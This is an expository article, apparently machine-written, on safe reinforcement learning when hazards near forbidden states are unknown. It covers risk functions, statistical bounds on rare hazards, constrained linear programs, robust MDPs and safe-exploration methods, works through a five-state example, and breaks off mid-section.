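# Safe reinforcement learning when transition probabilities near forbidden states are unknown

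## The problem of learning about danger without entering it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that certain outcomes, such as a robot striking a wall or a treatment harming a patient, stay rare or never happen. When this requirement applies during learning as well as afterwards, it conflicts with trial and error, because an agent without prior knowledge finds out which actions are dangerous by taking them.

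### States, episodes and risk

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of finite sets of states and actions, and the probability P(x,a,y) that taking action a in state x leads to state y. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) that the agent takes action a in state x.

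The forbidden set U contains the states to avoid, the goal set E contains the states where the task succeeds, and the living states H are all the rest. An episode starts in a living state and runs until the agent reaches E or U. The hitting time of a set is the first time step at which the agent is in it. The hitting times of U and E are τ_U and τ_E, and τ is the earlier of the two.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) considers what happens without a goal set. If the agent has a fixed positive chance b of entering U at every step and nothing else ends the episode, its chance of staying out for t steps is (1 − b)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows, however small b is. A limit on the danger at each step therefore allows behaviour that is certain to end in U. This argument requires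 the chance to stay above some fixed positive b. If it falls fast enough over time, the agent may stay out for good. With a goal that ends the episode, safety can instead be measured by the probability that the agent reaches U before the goal.

That number is the safety function, or risk. For a policy π and a starting state x,

$$S_\pi(x) = \Pr(\tau_U < \tau_E \mid X_0 = x).$$

A policy is p-safe at x if S(x) ≤ p, where p is a limit that the designer chooses. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) builds its theory on this definition. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) uses nearly the same definition, based on the probability of visiting the unsafe states before a terminal state.

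The risk concerns a whole episode. Its one-step counterpart is the hazard, the probability that action a in state x leads straight into U:

$$\kappa(x,a) = \sum_{y \in U} P(x,a,y).$$

A short argument connects the two. Only the first entry into U counts, so the events "first entry at step 1", "first entry at step 2" and so on exclude one another, and their probabilities add up to exactly S(x). Now take any one step. If the agent is still in a living state X_t and takes action A_t, its chance of entering U on that step is κ(X_t,A_t), by definition. Averaging over the places where the agent might be at time t, and then adding over all t, gives

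$$S_\pi(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(t<\tau,\; X_{t+1}\in U) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\kappa(X_t,A_t)\right].$$

The risk at x is the average total hazard that the agent meets before the episode ends. Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove this in matrix form, multiplying the expected number of visits to each living state by the hazard there and summing the results. The proof requires that the agent eventually leaves the living states, since otherwise the expected number of visits could be infinite. The hazards along one route can sum to more than 1, but the average of these sums over all routes cannot. For example, an agent that faces a hazard of 0.5 at every step, with no goal to reach, lasts two steps on average, so its average total hazard is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

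The formula expresses a probability as an expected sum of κ over the agent's actions, and most algorithms for constrained MDPs accept constraints on such sums. The two are equal because the sum stops at the first entry into U. Without that stop they can differ, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots that must keep their chance of a collision during an episode below a threshold. Suppose an agent enters U in one episode out of ten and spends five steps there each time. Its probability of entry is 0.1, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the expected count is never smaller than the probability, so a designer can limit the probability by limiting the count, although this rules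 out some policies that were safe enough.

A looser threshold on expected cost can make the constraint too permissive. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such a constraint can accept a violation in every trajectory as long as the total stays within budget. The average also hides how much damage varies between episodes. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the best policy under a limit c on expected damage takes the damaging action with probability c/(1 + c) each time the choice arises. With c = 5, that policy meets its limit exactly, but about 13% of episodes end with more than ten units of damage. The best policy under a strict cap of five units incurs exactly five units of damage in every episode.

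### A five-state example

Mazumdar and colleagues illustrate their method on an MDP small enough to check by hand. States 1, 2 and 3 are living states, state 4 is forbidden and state 5 is the goal. Every episode starts in state 1, and the agent can take either of two actions in any living state. No action leads to state 1.

| State | Action | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 (forbidden) | To 5 (goal) | Reward |
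|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The column for state 4 gives the probability of entering the forbidden state. Neither action in state 1 leads there directly. Action 1 usually moves the agent to state 2, and action 2 usually moves it to state 3. In either of those states, action 1 leads to the forbidden state with probability 0.8, while action 2 never does. Action 2 always reaches the goal from state 3. From state 2, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves the agent to state 3. Every episode ends within three steps.

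The rewards encourage risk. An agent indifferent to danger would take action 2 in state 1 and action 1 from then on, which earns 4.8 on average at a risk of 0.8. An agent that always takes action 2 earns 2.02 with no risk.

If the agent instead tosses a fair coin for every action, as a learner with no information might, it visits state 2 with probability 0.5 and state 3 with probability 0.55, including detours from state 2. The average hazard in both states is half of 0.8, or 0.4, so the risk from state 1 is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.42. Ten episodes of learning this way lead to about four entries into the forbidden state.

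### Why the unknown hazards are the hard ones

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute the risk of any policy before the agent moves. In reinforcement learning these probabilities are unknown, and *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that the agent can evaluate them only through experience.

The agent can learn some transition probabilities safely, but to learn others it has to risk entering the forbidden state. It can take action 1 in state 1 as often as it likes to learn where that leads, provided that it takes action 2 afterwards. To learn the hazard of action 1 in state 3, it has to take that action there, and ten trials will put it in the forbidden state about eight times. Only the states next to U have hazards above zero. In the example, these are states 2 and 3, which form a buffer around U that Mazumdar and colleagues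 call a "proxy set". Each time the agent tries an untested action in one of these states to learn how to avoid U, it may enter U.

Any sound method has to allow for uncertainty in its estimated probabilities. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) list three problems with planning as though observed frequencies were the true probabilities: the planning problem may have no solution under the estimates, the solution may be unsafe under the true probabilities, and the agent explores too little. The five-state example shows the second problem. If the agent has tried action 1 in state 3 twice and reached the goal both times, which happens in 4% of cases, the estimated hazard is zero, and a planner that uses this estimate will choose the action with reward 4 every time. The 2024 algorithm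 also gives an untried action an estimated hazard of zero, because it divides the number of observed moves by the number of trials, or by one if there were none.

Small hazards pose a different problem because they are hard to detect by trial. A few trials are enough to expose a hazard of 0.8, but an action with a hazard of 0.00001 leads into U only once in 100,000 trials on average. An agent that has tried the action a thousand times has a 99% chance of never having entered U that way, in which case its record of the action is the same as for a harmless one.

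### What a clean record proves

Statisticians in medicine met this question earlier, in the form of complications that had not yet occurred. Suppose the agent tries an action n times in the same state, without a single entry into U. If the true hazard is κ, and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − κ)^n. The larger the hazard, the less likely the record. The 95% upper bound u is the hazard at which a clean record would have had a probability of just 5%:

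$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give this exact form for any error level α, with α in place of 0.05. The familiar shortcut follows from taking logarithms. The left-hand equation becomes n ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small u the logarithm ln(1 − u) is close to −u, which leaves

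$$u \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons for more than 30 trials, so that they don't take a complication rate of zero as proof that a procedure is harmless. With fewer trials, the rule somewhat overstates the upper bound. After ten trials without a complication, it gives 0.3, while the exact formula gives 0.26.

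The rule can also be solved for the number of trials that a given limit requires. To conclude with 95% confidence that a hazard is at most 0.1, the agent needs about 30 clean trials (29 by the exact formula). For a limit of 0.00001, it needs about 300,000. Each episode of the five-state example visits state 3 at most once, so 300,000 trials there would take at least 300,000 episodes.

Every trial must also avoid U. The test is long enough that an action whose hazard is exactly at the limit will lead into U at least once with probability 95%. Even an action with a tenth of that hazard fails the test about a quarter of the time. Testing from scratch therefore causes few accidents only when an action is much safer than the limit requires, and the agent does not know in advance which actions are that safe.

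Each bound is wrong up to 5% of the time, and a risk calculation uses many of them. With ten state-action pairs and independent data, the chance that all ten bounds hold may be as low as 60%. Requiring 99.5% confidence in each bound fixes this but raises the factor from 3 to 5.3, so the agent needs more trials of every pair. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object more generally that upper bounds adopted out of caution can backfire when they are used as estimates in later calculations. Ten clean trials of action 2 in state 3 leave an upper bound of 0.26 on a hazard that is really zero. Under a limit of p = 0.1, a planner that treats 0.26 as the hazard will reject the safest move in the example. They recommend stating existing knowledge explicitly as a prior probability distribution and carrying all the remaining uncertainty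 forward. For a learner near forbidden states, the result then depends on the prior being right about events the agent has never seen.

### Three meanings of "safe during learning"

Papers that claim safety during learning may offer different guarantees. Some guarantee safety only for the final policy. Wachi and colleagues note this for each algorithm in their survey, and among the methods they list for limiting expected cumulative cost while the agent interacts with its environment, only one has a guarantee that covers training. Guarantees that cover training also differ in what they require of each episode.

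The strictest requirement is that the agent never enters U. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints of this type, which must hold with probability one even in training, and cites planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. In the five-state example, the agent can then take only action 2 in states 2 and 3. No number of trials can establish that an action meets the requirement, because the bound 3/n never reaches zero. The agent has to know from another source that certain actions have a hazard of exactly zero.

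A p-safe agent may enter U with probability at most p in each episode, and this risk accumulates over episodes. If the risk is 0.01 per episode, the agent has a 63% chance of entering U at least once in 100 episodes. Whether this is tolerable depends on what U represents. It might be acceptable if entering U means that a robot bumps into a padded barrier, but it plainly isn't if the robot works beside people.

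The agent cannot verify that a policy is p-safe, because the risk depends on probabilities it has only estimated. The guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policies the agent uses are p-safe. In the 2024 experiment by Mazumdar and colleagues, the limit p is 0.5 and the confidence level, 1 − δ, is 98%. The limit applies to the risk from random outcomes of the agent's moves within an episode, while the confidence level accounts for the possibility that an unrepresentative sample has misled the algorithm.

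When the data are misleading, the true risk may be as high as 1, so the overall probability of an entry in a given episode can be as high as (1 − δ)p + δ. For the figures above that is 0.51, only slightly more than 0.5. With p = 0.00001 and a confidence of 95%, however, it is about 0.05, so a small p is of little use unless δ is small too.

The notation can be confusing. Chen and colleagues use δ for the limit on the risk itself, not a confidence level, so their "(1 − δ)-safe" policy is what others call p-safe with p = δ. Mestres and colleagues also use δ for the limit on risk, and use δ with a bar for the chance that the estimates behind a single policy update are badly off.

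Their guarantee weakens over a long run. After K updates, it holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability allowed for each update. If δ is 0.001, the guaranteed confidence is 90% after 100 updates and zero after 1,000. Even when the guarantee holds, the risk may slightly exceed its limit, by a margin that reflects estimation error, unless the designer tightens the constraint by the same margin beforehand. By their formula, keeping the sampling error in the estimated risk to 0.01 at the same δ requires at least 166,000 episodes per update.

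## Computing the risk when transition probabilities are known or bounded, up to 2023

When the transition probabilities are known, solving a set of linear equations gives the risk of a fixed policy. The best policy within a risk limit can be found with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Later learning algorithms use the same calculations, with estimates in place of the known probabilities.

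### From hybrid systems to finite models

The idea of p-safety comes from control engineering, where researchers first applied it to stochastic hybrid systems. These combine continuous motion with sudden random changes, as when a machine's temperature drifts smoothly until a part fails. In a 2017 conference paper on such systems, Rafael Wisniewski and Manuela Bujorianu posed an optimisation problem for computing p-safety using barrier certificates, according to their later *Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2021). A barrier certificate is a non-negative function of the state whose average value never rises as the system moves. If the function is at least 1 everywhere in the forbidden set and at most 0.1 at the starting point, the probability of entry is at most 0.1, because a higher probability would push the average above its starting value.

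*p-Safe Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Processes* (Wisniewski, Bujorianu and Sloth, 2020) gave a fuller definition, with a time horizon and two forms of safety. Strong p-safety requires the risk to be at most p from every starting point in a set, while weak p-safety applies the limit to the average risk over random starting points. A system can therefore be weakly p-safe even if some starting points are dangerous. For example, if it starts at a point with a risk of 0.9 in 5% of cases and at a point with no risk otherwise, the average is 0.045. The 2021 paper removed the time horizon, since adding a clock to the state covers the case with a deadline.

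In this early work, the task was to verify a controller that was already fixed. The computation was also heavy, because the method of Wisniewski and colleagues uses polynomials, and the number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree six in ten variables already has 8,008 terms, so the method suits systems with few dimensions.

Finite models avoid most of this difficulty. *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* (Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris, 2021) studied systems that move randomly between discrete states, with no actions to choose. *Safe Dynamic Programming*, from the same year, added actions and the choice of policy. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's journal article *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) then developed algorithms based on linear and dynamic programming. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, the 2023 model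 lets the process leave the forbidden set and go on to the goal, so it needs two measures to track visits. Their 2024 version stops the episode at the first entry into the forbidden set and needs only one measure.

### A recursion for the risk

Consider the agent's first move from a living state x. It may enter U at once, which has probability κ(x,a) under action a. It may reach the goal, after which there is no further risk. Otherwise it moves to another living state y, where the remaining risk is S(y). Averaging over the policy's choice of action gives

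$$S_\pi(x)=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\left[\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,S_\pi(y)\right].$$

The inner sum covers only living states, because κ already accounts for direct entry. Each living state has one such equation, and together the equations determine the risk everywhere.

Bujorianu and colleagues calculate the risk in a small chain with loops. From state 2, the chain enters the forbidden state with probability 0.1, leaves the region of interest with probability 0.5, which counts as reaching the goal, and otherwise stays in state 2. Staying doesn't affect the eventual outcome, so the risk from state 2 is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6. From state 1, the chain moves to state 2 with probability 0.4, leaves with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays. It therefore eventually reaches state 2 with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 4/7, and the risk from state 1 is 4/7 × 1/6 = 2/21.

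For larger models, Wisniewski and Bujorianu write the equations as S = QS + K, where the matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving between living states under the policy and K contains the hazards. They prove that repeatedly replacing S with QS + K converges to the true risk from any initial guess, provided that the agent eventually leaves the living states. If the initial guess is zero, the result after n rounds is the probability of entering U within n steps.

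The condition about leaving matters because if an action keeps the agent in the same state forever, the equation for that state reduces to S(x) = S(x), which any number satisfies. The true risk there is zero, but the equations alone don't determine it.

To find the lowest possible risk, the designer replaces the average over actions with a minimum:

$$S^*(x)=\min_a\left[\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,S^*(y)\right].$$

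Dynamic programming solves a long decision problem one state at a time, using the values of the states that may come next, and produces a policy with a single fixed action in each state. *Probabilistic regulation in stochastic hybrid systems subject to safety constraints* contains a similar result for hybrid systems, where such a policy suffices when the only aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a target before entering a set of fatal states. The problem becomes difficult when the agent must also pursue reward.

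### The best policy within a risk limit

The linear program does not choose the action probabilities directly. Its variables are the occupation measure γ(x,a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state x during an episode. For a fixed starting state x₀, the program is

$$\max_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_{x\in H}\sum_a \gamma(x,a)\,r(x,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a\gamma(y,a)=\mathbf 1[y=x_0]+\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)P(x,a,y)\quad\text{for every } y\in H,$$

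$$\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,\kappa(x,a)\le p.$$

The objective is the expected total reward, with r(x,a) the reward for action a in state x. The equations balance the flow of visits: the number of times the agent acts in a state equals the number of times it arrives there, counting the start as one arrival. The last line limits the average total hazard, which equals the risk at the starting state. Given a solution, the designer recovers the policy by dividing,

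$$\pi(a|x)=\frac{\gamma(x,a)}{\sum_b\gamma(x,b)},$$

and may choose any action in states that the agent never visits. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the general approach to Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs.

The five-state example is small enough to solve by hand. Let m be the expected number of visits to state 2, and let u and v be the expected number of times the agent takes the dangerous action 1 in states 2 and 3. The number of visits to state 3 is then 1 − 0.8m − 0.2u, and adding up the rewards gives

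$$2+0.2m+0.8u+3v.$$

Both dangerous actions have a hazard of 0.8, so the limit p = 0.5 caps u + v at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. An extra unit of v adds 3 to the reward, while an extra unit of u adds only 0.8, so the agent should take all its risk in state 3, with u = 0 and v = 0.625. Shifting a small amount from v to u loses 2 units of reward per unit shifted, even after m adjusts. The term 0.2m rewards frequent visits to state 2, but the agent must still reach state 3 at least 0.625 times on average. This limits m to 0.46875, which the agent reaches by taking action 1 in state 1 with probability 0.4609375.

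Mazumdar and colleagues publish the same policy. Its details are as follows.

| State | Probability of action 1 | Probability of action 2 | Expected visits | Expected reward collected there | Risk from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4609375 | 0.5390625 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.46875 | 0.46875 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The recursion confirms the last column. In state 3 the agent always takes the dangerous action, so the risk is 0.8. From state 2 it reaches state 3 with probability 0.2, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The first move leads to state 2 with probability 0.46875 and to state 3 with probability 0.53125, so the total risk is 0.46875 × 0.16 + 0.53125 × 0.8 = 0.5. The rewards add up to 3.96875, as published.

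Choosing randomly between actions 1 and 2 in state 1 considerably increases the reward achievable within the risk limit. Among policies that always take the same action in a given state, the best one within the limit takes action 1 in state 1 and otherwise matches the published policy. It earns 3.02 at a risk of 0.224. Switching to action 2 in state 1 raises the reward to 4.78 and the risk to 0.736. The first policy is below the limit and the second exceeds it, so the best policy mixes them.

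Larger problems also need little randomness. A linear program has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. Here the constraints are one flow equation per living state and one risk limit. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have two. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

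### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal for the remaining problem, whatever has happened so far. A limit on the risk from the starting state breaks this principle. If the agent started in state 3 with the same limit of 0.5, it could take action 1 with probability at most 0.625, for a reward of 2.875. Yet the best policy from state 1 always takes action 1 in state 3, at a risk of 0.8. This policy meets the limit only because the agent often ends its episode safely from state 2 instead, so what the agent may do in state 3 depends on the risk along routes it didn't take.

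*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) attributes a counterexample of this kind to Haviv. It addresses the problem by treating the reward and the constraint as opposing sides in a game, which leads to a penalty for risk. In the five-state example, suppose the agent receives a penalty of λ for each unit of risk. With λ fixed, the constraint disappears, and dynamic programming can maximise the reward minus the penalty.

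At λ = 3.4375, the policies with rewards 3.02 and 4.78 are equally good, each worth 2.25 after subtracting the risk penalty. Dynamic programming selects the riskier policy if λ is slightly lower and the safer one if it is slightly higher, so the designer still has to find the right mixture of the two. However, adding back the penalty for the permitted risk of 0.5 gives the best achievable reward, 2.25 + 3.4375 × 0.5 = 3.96875. In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove that their constrained problem has no duality gap, meaning that solving it with penalties gives the same optimal value.

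Their problem differs from the linear program above by requiring the risk to be at most p from every living state, not only from the start. The published policy for the five-state example would violate this stricter constraint because its risk in state 3 is 0.8. The best policy that satisfies the constraint earns a reward of about 3.77. Its risk from state 1 is also exactly 0.5, so the extra protection in states 2 and 3 lowers the reward by about 0.2 without making the whole episode safer. That protection may still be worthwhile if the agent could be restarted midway, or if someone is accountable for its behaviour from any state it reaches.

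They also propose a rule, *relative safety*, that the agent can apply one state at a time. The one-step probability of entering U must be at most q times the one-step probability of reaching the goal. With q = p/(1 − p), this guarantees a risk of at most p if the episode eventually ends. (They state the converse in their lemma, but the proof supports this direction.) Because each state now has its own constraint, dynamic programming works again. For p = 0.5, q is 1, and in the five-state example the rule gives the same reward of 3.77.

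The rule can be far too strict elsewhere. A state with a hazard of 0.01 and no direct route to the goal fails the rule for any q, even if every other move from that state leads to a completely safe state.

### Why the episode needs an end

If no goal ends the episode and the hazard never falls below some positive level, the agent is certain to enter U eventually, as the previous section explained. Mazumdar and colleagues claim more broadly in a lemma that, without a goal, any policy that meets a limit below 1 on the probability of being in the unsafe state at a given time will eventually enter that state. Their proof covers only a constant positive hazard, and the lemma is false for a policy with no hazard, which meets any such limit and never enters the unsafe state.

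If the hazard shrinks over time, eventual entry is certain only when the hazards at each step add up to infinity. Hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and the agent has a 50% chance of staying out forever. If the hazards are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite. The chance of staying out for t steps is then 1/(t + 1), which falls towards zero, so the agent is certain to enter eventually.

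In a finite MDP with a fixed policy, each state has one fixed hazard, so hazards cannot fade in this way. An agent that keeps returning to a state with a positive hazard will eventually enter U. It can avoid U forever only if it ends up in a state from which its policy never leads to U.

The lemma's conclusion holds for an older notion of safety. *State-feedback control of Markov chains with safety bounds* describes work that defined safety as an upper bound on the probability of being in each state, and analysed chains in which every state can be reached from every other. If such a chain is finite, it visits every state repeatedly, so a bound of 0.01 on the probability of being in an unsafe state limits how much time the system spends there but cannot prevent it from entering that state.

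If an agent has a probability b of entering a forbidden state and a probability g of reaching the goal at every step, its risk of ever entering a forbidden state is b/(b + g). With b = 0.001 and g = 0.1, the risk is about 0.0099, whereas without the goal it would be 1. Mazumdar and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every episode ends within a known number of steps. This agent does not satisfy that assumption because, although it is certain to finish, it might take any number of steps. The linear program still applies because the expected number of visits is finite.

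If an episode might never end, even choosing the form of the policy becomes difficult. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum et al., 2026) studies an agent with two actions in its starting state. One action keeps it there. The other ends the episode with probability 0.1, in which case the agent reaches the forbidden state with probability β and the goal otherwise.

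Suppose β = 0.2 and the risk limit is 0.16. If a stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities at every visit, gives the second action any positive probability, the episode eventually ends and the risk is 0.2, which is too high. A stationary policy that meets the limit therefore never takes the second action, so the agent never reaches the goal. The agent can instead hold a lottery at the start, committing with probability 0.8 to always taking the second action and otherwise staying put. Its risk is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.64. Making β smaller, and the risk limit with it, brings the advantage of the lottery as close to 1 as desired.

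This corrects an earlier method from Ávila and Junca's *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018), which records whether the agent has already visited the forbidden set but otherwise uses stationary policies. In a six-state test with a required safety level of 0.85, the lottery of Omidi and colleagues reaches the goal with probability 0.537, while the stationary policy that the older method derives from the same linear program reaches it with probability 0.383. This problem does not arise if every policy eventually ends the episode, as in the five-state example, because a stationary policy can then reproduce the expected visits of any other policy.

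### When the probabilities are only bounded

Designers rarely know transition probabilities exactly, but they may know ranges. In an interval MDP, each probability has a lower and an upper bound. A robust MDP allows more general uncertainty sets, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) gave an influential account of planning with them. The bounds may come from engineering knowledge or data. They also arise when engineers divide a continuous system into finitely many regions, since different points in one region can have different transition probabilities. *Unifying Safety Approaches for Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) describes how to use such finite models to bound the probability of safety and compares this approach with barrier functions.

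The recursion needs one change. For each action, it now uses the most dangerous distribution that the bounds allow:

$$\bar S_\pi(x)=\sum_a\pi(a|x)\max_{P(x,a,\cdot)}\left[\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,\bar S_\pi(y)\right].$$

With intervals, a simple algorithm finds this maximum. It ranks the possible next states by risk, with forbidden states at 1 and goal states at 0. It gives each state its lower-bound probability, then adds the remaining probability to the riskiest state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the next riskiest, until the total is 1. If the risks of the next states are not yet known, they start at zero and the algorithm repeats the calculation until the values settle.

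Suppose, in the five-state example, that the probability of moving from state 2 to state 3 under action 2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and that the probability of reaching the goal lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The lower bounds sum to 0.8. The worst case assigns the remaining 0.2 to state 3, which is riskier than the goal, raising its probability to 0.3. If the hazard of action 1 in state 3 can also vary by 0.1, its worst value is 0.9. The worst-case risk is then 0.9 in state 3 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 in state 2. From state 1, the published policy has a worst-case risk of 0.46875 × 0.27 + 0.53125 × 0.9, or about 0.605, which exceeds its limit of 0.5.

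| Change to the nominal probabilities | Risk from state 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| From state 2, move 0.1 from the goal to state 3 | 0.538 |
| From state 3, move 0.1 from the goal to the forbidden state | 0.563 |
| Both of these | 0.605 |
| On the first move, shift 0.1 from state 2 to state 3 | 0.564 |
| All three | 0.668 |

Each single change raises the risk by the number of visits to the state where it occurs, times the probability moved, times the difference in risk between the two destinations. For the hazard in state 3, this is 0.625 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.0625. For the first move, it is 1 × 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.16) = 0.064, slightly more, although no action in state 1 can lead directly to the forbidden state. Every episode passes through state 1, and under this policy the risks from states 2 and 3 differ greatly. Knowing the hazards next to U accurately is therefore not enough to calculate the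 risk of such a policy.

A planner can also choose a policy that limits the worst-case risk. If only the probabilities in states 2 and 3 vary, as in the fourth row of the table, the best policy with a worst-case risk of at most 0.5 always takes action 2 in states 1 and 2, and takes action 1 in state 3 with probability 0.597. The policy now randomizes in state 3 instead of state 1. Under the nominal probabilities, it earns a reward of about 3.67 at a risk of 0.44, so protecting against these errors lowers the reward by about 0.3.

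Worst-case calculations with bounded transition probabilities may overstate the risk, because they assume that every probability takes its worst value at once, even when the errors have a common cause that would make some of them cancel. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, reduces this pessimism by using models that specify which variables depend on which. This narrows the uncertainty sets, tightens the bounds on safety, and saves memory.

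Wide intervals raise the worst-case risk especially sharply when the agent can loop. For the agent with risk b/(b + g), doubling the hazard from 0.001 to 0.002 and halving the chance of reaching the goal from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the risk from about 0.01 to about 0.04. If the lower bound on g is zero, the worst-case risk is 1 for any positive hazard, because the bounds then allow an episode with no way to reach the goal. If the agent has never tried an action beside U and the designer knows nothing about it, its hazard could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The worst-case calculation treats that action as certain to lead into U, so an agent with no other information about the states beside U cannot justify any action there.

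## Exploring outward from states known to be safe, 2012 to 2022

The first methods for justifying untried actions start the agent in a small region that the designer knows to be safe, and let it enter a new state only when existing knowledge shows that the state is safe too. Each observation may show that more states are safe, so the region grows outward. This requires observations inside the region to carry some information about the states just outside it, and the methods differ mainly in where that information comes from.

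### Keeping a way back

Classical exploration algorithms such as R-max reward the agent for trying unfamiliar actions. Their guarantees assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, however, cannot get back into the air by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before exploring much.

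They required the agent to keep a way back. The agent starts with a belief β, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities P. It follows an exploration policy π from a home state x₀ until a random recall time T, then switches to a return policy ρ. The exploration policy is acceptable if there is some ρ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{P}\big(\text{return to } x_0 \text{ under } \rho, \text{ after following } \pi \text{ until } T\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \eta,$$

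where η is the required probability of return. (Their symbol for it is δ.) In the five-state example no action leads back to state 1, so the nearest equivalent of returning is reaching the goal. A return probability of at least η then means a risk of at most 1 − η.

Planning with the average transition probabilities can make an unsafe plan look safe, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with a small counterexample. In their example, the only way back is through a door that is either always open or permanently locked, each with probability 0.5. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of being trapped. But under the average probabilities, every attempt to open the door has a 50% chance of succeeding, so the agent would always get through eventually.

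Deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter constraint that a linear program can handle. The planner does use the average probabilities, but subtracts a penalty for each action:

$$\sum_y \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\max\big(0,\ \bar P(x,a,y)-P(x,a,y)\big)\big],$$

where P̄ is the average of P under the belief. The penalty is the expected shortfall of the true probabilities below their averages, and it is zero for an action whose probabilities the agent already knows. Their main theorem proves that the corrected value never exceeds the true probability of return. It can be well below it, though. In one grid world, a move east left the agent with a return probability of 0.8, but the planner allowed the move only when η was 0.6 or lower.

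In another simulation, a rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Over 15,000 steps, the rover reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of remaining uncertainty, by 7,680 with η = 0.98 and by 35,975 with η = 0.70. A rover with no safety constraint reduced it by only 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater, and one that applied the constraint to the average probabilities did just as badly.

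The guarantee limits the risk of each plan separately. The published algorithm makes a new plan after every step, taking the agent's current position as the new home state, so the total risk over 15,000 steps could be much larger than that limit. The guarantee also depends on the belief, because safe exploration is possible only if the belief links different transitions. The rover's belief concerned the heights of the ground, so by measuring one height from a distance, it learned about every move to or from that spot. If it had treated each move as unrelated to the others, it could have learned about a slope only by driving down it.

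### Growing the safe set one observation at a time

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, did without a prior belief. They assumed that each action in a given state always has the same outcome, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and that similar actions in similar states have similar outcomes. Two known numbers, called Lipschitz constants, say how similar. If action a′ in state x′ led to y′, then action a in state x must lead to somewhere within

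$$L_x\,d(x,x')+L_a\,d(a,a')$$

of y′, where d measures distance. Every past observation gives one such region, and their overlap, F(x,a), contains all the possible outcomes of an untried action. The safe set then grows as follows.

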